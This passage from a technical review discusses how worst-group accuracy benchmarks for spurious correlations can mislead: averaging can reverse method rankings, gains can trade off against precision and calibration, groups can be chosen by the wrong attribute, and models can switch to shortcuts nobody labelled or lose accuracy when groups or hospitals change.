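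Two papers examine benchmark validity in neighbouring fields. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests on data from new sources don't include the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. ERM often does best on them, so they would fall short of the first criterion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent validity to 56 AI benchmarks and tests separately whether benchmarks for different concepts disagree. It compares model rankings instead of scores, and leaves out four benchmarks with saturated scores and four whose results depended on formatting. Similar checks would make the correlations between worst-group benchmarks easier to trust.

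### How an average can reverse the order

Papers often summarise results on several datasets by averaging worst-group accuracy. That average can depend heavily on one dataset, as in Idrissi and colleagues' scores for the three methods that use attribute labels in training.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Group subsampling | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.9% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| Waterbirds | 87.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
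| CivilComments | 69.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Mean of all four | 80.5% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Mean without MultiNLI | 81.3% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| Mean rank over all four | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Group DRO leads group subsampling by 9.1 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 on CelebA, but trails it by 2.0 on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CivilComments. Its lead averages 1.6 points across the four datasets. Without MultiNLI, it trails by an average of 0.9 points. Leaving out any other single dataset keeps it ahead, by an average of 1.7 to 2.8 points.

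The reversed order isn't evidence that group subsampling is better, because random variation between training runs alone gives the 0.9-point difference a standard error of about 0.7 points. The lead on MultiNLI is far larger than its standard error of about 0.5 points. The scores are therefore consistent with no real difference on three datasets and a large one on MultiNLI, which neither average shows. Bell and colleagues' advice to average only over valid benchmarks would exclude MultiNLI, the only dataset on which these methods clearly differ.

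The reversal also depends on which paper's scores are used. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists the same scores for group reweighting as Idrissi and colleagues, but higher ones for group DRO on Waterbirds (91.4%) and CelebA (88.9%). With those scores, group DRO would average 83.4% without MultiNLI and stay ahead of group subsampling, but the two methods would have been tuned differently.

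An average also gives more influence to datasets where scores vary widely. In Bell and colleagues' runs, the methods' scores were more than four times as spread out on CheXpert as on Waterbirds. An average that includes both will therefore mostly favor class balancing, which is what works on CheXpert. Averaging ranks avoids this, but it counts group DRO's 9.1-point lead on MultiNLI the same as a lead of a tenth of a point.

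Papers also differ in which datasets they use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* uses Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so an average of its results would miss any advantage a method has only on MultiNLI. Readers need the score for each dataset, with its uncertainty, to judge which results matter for their own problem. A developer whose data contain a rare but misleading word has good reason to prefer group DRO, while one whose data look more like CelebA could start with group subsampling, which trains much faster.

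## What a higher worst-group score leaves out

Worst-group accuracy counts one kind of error, on groups chosen in advance, in data much like the training data. A method can reliably raise this score and still produce a model that does badly in other ways.

### Precision

Group accuracies measure, for example, the share of ill patients that a model classifies as ill. A doctor reading the model's output needs to know its precision, which is the share of patients classified as ill who really are. Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy in SubpopBench with worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any label. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, and the relationship was nearly linear.

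A rare label is enough to produce this pattern. The table shows a hypothetical model applied to 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, at a high and a low threshold. The scores of ill and healthy patients are about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

| | High threshold: called ill | High threshold: called healthy | Low threshold: called ill | Low threshold: called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
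| 900 healthy patients | 42 | 858 | 180 | 720 |

If each label is a group, the lower threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 80%. But the precision of "ill" predictions falls from 54% (50 of 92) to 31% (80 of 260). There are nine healthy patients for every ill one, so raising the false positive rate by one point adds nine false alarms, while raising the true positive rate by one point adds one correct detection. Group accuracies don't depend on this ratio, because each is computed within a single label.

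The trade-off that Yang and colleagues call intrinsic applies only between models that separate the labels equally well. If better features moved the two sets of scores 2.5 standard deviations apart, the model could find the same 80 ill patients with only 44 false alarms, a precision of 65%. The falling precision in SubpopBench therefore suggests that many methods raised their worst-group scores mainly by predicting the rare label more often, which fits the earlier results on class balancing.

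### Calibration

Balancing the groups also changes what a model's scores mean. Suppose a model is trained on CelebA with all four groups weighted equally, and is well calibrated on data with that balance. In the balanced data, photographs that it scores as 90% likely to show blond hair would include nine blond people for every non-blond person. The original data has 3.1 non-blond women for every blond woman, and 48 non-blond men for every blond man. At those ratios, about 74% of the women with this score would be blond, but only 16% of the men. A developer could rescale the scores separately for each sex, but the model's output would then depend on perceived sex again.

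*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar conflict in chest X-ray models. For the label "No Finding", it compared how often each model called ill patients healthy in different demographic groups. Models with smaller differences in this error rate tended to have larger differences in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The models with smaller error-rate differences also had lower average precision and a lower average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found. Earlier theoretical work had shown that equalised odds and calibration within each group generally can't both hold.

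### Losses in the other groups

Worst-group accuracy cannot rise just because the better-off groups get worse, since the worst group itself has to improve. The group gap, however, can shrink partly for that reason. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, by Jo, Kim and Chae, lists these results for CelebA:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Group gap |
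|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 47.7% | 47.2 points |
| JTT | 88.1% | 81.5% | 6.6 points |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 89.9% | 88.8% | 1.1 points |
| Group DRO | 92.6% | 89.3% | 3.3 points |

JTT reduces the gap by 40.6 points, and a sixth of that reduction comes from the fall in average accuracy. In 1,000 photographs with the same group proportions as the training set, JTT classifies about three more blond men correctly than ERM does, but makes about 71 more mistakes on everyone else.

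The size of this loss varies between methods. Correct-N-Contrast, which pulls together the features of examples that share a label but not an attribute, is only half a point behind group DRO on the worst group, but it makes 27 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs. Its group gap is still the smaller of the two, so ranking the methods by gap would favor the one that makes more mistakes.

### Grouping by the wrong attribute

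A difference in accuracy between two demographic groups doesn't show what causes it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. Once they balanced the test images for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

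Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four partly artificial datasets, each with a shortcut and a second attribute:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived sex | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

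In the training data, the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples with one value of the second attribute and 80% of examples with the other. In the test data, the shortcut, the label and the second attribute are unrelated. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models using ERM, group DRO, group resampling and two methods that change the model itself: domain-independent learning, which gives each group its own final classifier, and CFair, which is meant to make the features of different groups alike. For each method, they varied the groups used in training but scored every model on the same groups.

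The next table shows results for group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets. The test data are split into two halves by the second attribute. Accuracy is for the half where it is lower, and the difference is the gap in accuracy between the halves. The last column measures how far the reweighted training data still are from the balanced test data.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Difference | Remaining imbalance |
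|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points | 0.527 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points | 0.527 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points | 0.527 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points | 0.113 |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points | 0 |

The imbalance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With two values each for the label, shortcut and second attribute, there are eight combinations. If $w_i$ is the share of combination $i$ after reweighting, the published values fit

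$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{w_i}$$

although the paper prints the two distributions the other way round. The second attribute was already balanced, alone and with the label, so resampling by it changed nothing. Resampling by shortcut and label made the misleading examples as common as the others, which removed most of the imbalance.

So the best way to help the worse-off half was to balance an attribute that didn't define it. Alloula and colleagues recommend choosing training groups by the cause of a disparity, while still measuring the disparity between the groups of interest. Similarly, if pacemakers or chest drains caused a difference between the race and sex groups in SubpopBench's version of CheXpert, balancing the patients by race and sex might not remove it.

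The evidence that a wrong grouping does harm is weaker than the evidence that the right one helps. Training with the second attribute alone gave worse results than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. But it lowered the averages above by only about a point, less than the standard deviation between runs, and random groups did about as badly. The clearest harm came from CFair on the digits, where the AUROC fell by 0.14. All the models used the same training settings, which may not have suited every method.

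Two other results suggest that imperfect group labels can still be useful. Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, and group DRO and resampling still outperformed ERM on average even when half of the examples had the wrong group label.

### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

Choosing groups by cause requires knowing the cause, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) explains why training data alone isn't enough to identify it. Two accounts of how the data arose can fit the same training set but imply that different features will still predict the label elsewhere. Researchers usually know some of the shortcuts in a dataset, and the paper also discusses what happens when they remove only those. Li and colleagues documented in 2023 that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which they named the Whac-a-Mole effect.

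For example, suppose the object in some photographs is too unclear to classify, but two shortcuts help predict its label. The background matches the label 95% of the time and a watermark matches it 80% of the time, independently of each other. A model that weighs the two shortcuts correctly always follows the background, because it is more reliable. If training prevents the model from following the background, it follows the watermark instead.

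| Photographs | Model that follows the background | Model that follows the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | 0% | 80% |
| Misleading watermark | 95% | 0% |
| All | 95% | 80% |

A researcher who had labelled only the backgrounds would see worst-group accuracy rise from 0% to 80%. The only sign of a problem would be lower average accuracy, which researchers often accept in return for robustness.

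The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise criticizes standard tests because they can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it now uses features relevant to the task. How often one shortcut replaces another is less clear. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for several shortcuts at once, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one, and describes the effects of such interactions as unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that there is no theory of when the Whac-a-Mole effect occurs.

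CelebA would allow a partial check with little extra work. After training a model with groups based on perceived sex, a researcher could recompute worst-group accuracy with groups based on smiling, eyeglasses or any of the other labels. Some groups would be very small, and the check would still not cover attributes that CelebA doesn't label.

### When the group itself changes

The usual benchmarks test models on groups that look much as they did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae instead made a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses and all of those in the test set do. Shen and colleagues repeated the test in September 2026.

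| Method | Usual CelebA | Glasses, Jo and colleagues | Glasses, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.7% | not tested | 25.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 35.9% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.4% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

PDE starts training on a balanced subset and adds data in stages. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 34.7 points when the blond men wore glasses, but its average accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.6%.

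The exact figures are uncertain. Most blond men in CelebA don't wear glasses, so if the test photographs came from the usual test set, fewer than 90 of them showed blond men with glasses. The two papers' scores for PDE also differ by 20 points. But every method tested on both versions lost at least 15 points, which is more than sampling error alone would explain.

Jo and colleagues propose hierarchical DRO to prepare models for such changes. During training, it shifts each example's features in the direction that raises the loss most, up to a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. Smaller groups have larger limits because a small sample is a poorer guide to what the group looks like elsewhere. The limit for blond men is about seven times that for non-blond women. Shen and colleagues learn these limits from validation data instead of fixing them by a rule, and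 reach 82.8% on the men with glasses.

Some changes within a group do less damage. In one version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are ducks and other waterfowl in training but seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% on the usual dataset to 91.7% on this version, because this version corrects the labels of three landbird species that the usual dataset labels as waterbirds. With corrected labels in both versions, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.7%.

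On text, the loss can cancel the whole benefit of group labels. In Shen and colleagues' CivilComments test, where the toxic comments about Black people change, group DRO scored 34.8% on the worst group and ERM scored 36.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their method scored 59.5% on the worst group, but its average accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 87.8% for group DRO.

### New hospitals

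When a model is used at another hospital, the patients, the equipment and how common each illness is can all change at once. In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested whether models that were fair at one hospital stayed fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, covering every combination of four labels, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three repetitions. They then tested the models on X-ray datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

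The fairness gap for each attribute was the difference in how often the model missed illness in two demographic groups, such as White and Black patients, or patients aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100. With ERM, the gap reached 30 points for age. The age gap for an enlarged heart was 20 points, and methods such as group DRO could close it in the Boston data with a similar overall AUROC.

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, whatever the label and attribute. Fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at new sites. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive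 one below 0.5. In those eight cases, a hospital elsewhere could not have relied on the Boston data to choose the fairest model.

One possible reason is the shared threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found race differences in false positive rates at a shared threshold, but no significant differences in AUROC. If a new scanner raised one group's scores by 0.3 standard deviations, that group's false positive rate could rise from 20% to 29% while its AUROC stayed the same. Label frequencies also differ between datasets. "No Finding" applies to 40% of the images in MIMIC-CXR but only 10% in CheXpert.

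Yang and colleagues measured differences between demographic groups, not worst-group accuracy, so their result doesn't establish how well worst-group accuracy carries over to new sites. They also found that models whose features contained less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, which gives developers something to look for before they have data from those sites. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic images of rare conditions and under-represented groups to the training data, and reported better fairness when the data changed.

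### Why the gain can still matter

None of these omissions makes a known failure acceptable. In Shen and colleagues' results, group DRO lost about 30 points on blond men with glasses but still scored 34 points higher than ERM. A developer who expected blond men to be common would have had good reason to use group DRO, even without foreseeing that they would wear glasses.

Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't usually mean lower average accuracy across groups. In SubpopBench, this average, called adjusted accuracy, rose with worst-group accuracy, again almost in a straight line. This is partly because the worst group is included in the average. If one of four groups gains 40 points and the others stay the same, adjusted accuracy rises by 10. It would fall if the other three lost more than 40 points in total, but the plotted results show no such general pattern.

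Pan and colleagues found a similar agreement when choosing which groups to collect more data from. For each measure, they calculated the change in group proportions that would improve it most, and in their experiments the two calculations led to similar choices. Collecting data to help the worst group will therefore often also help the average group.
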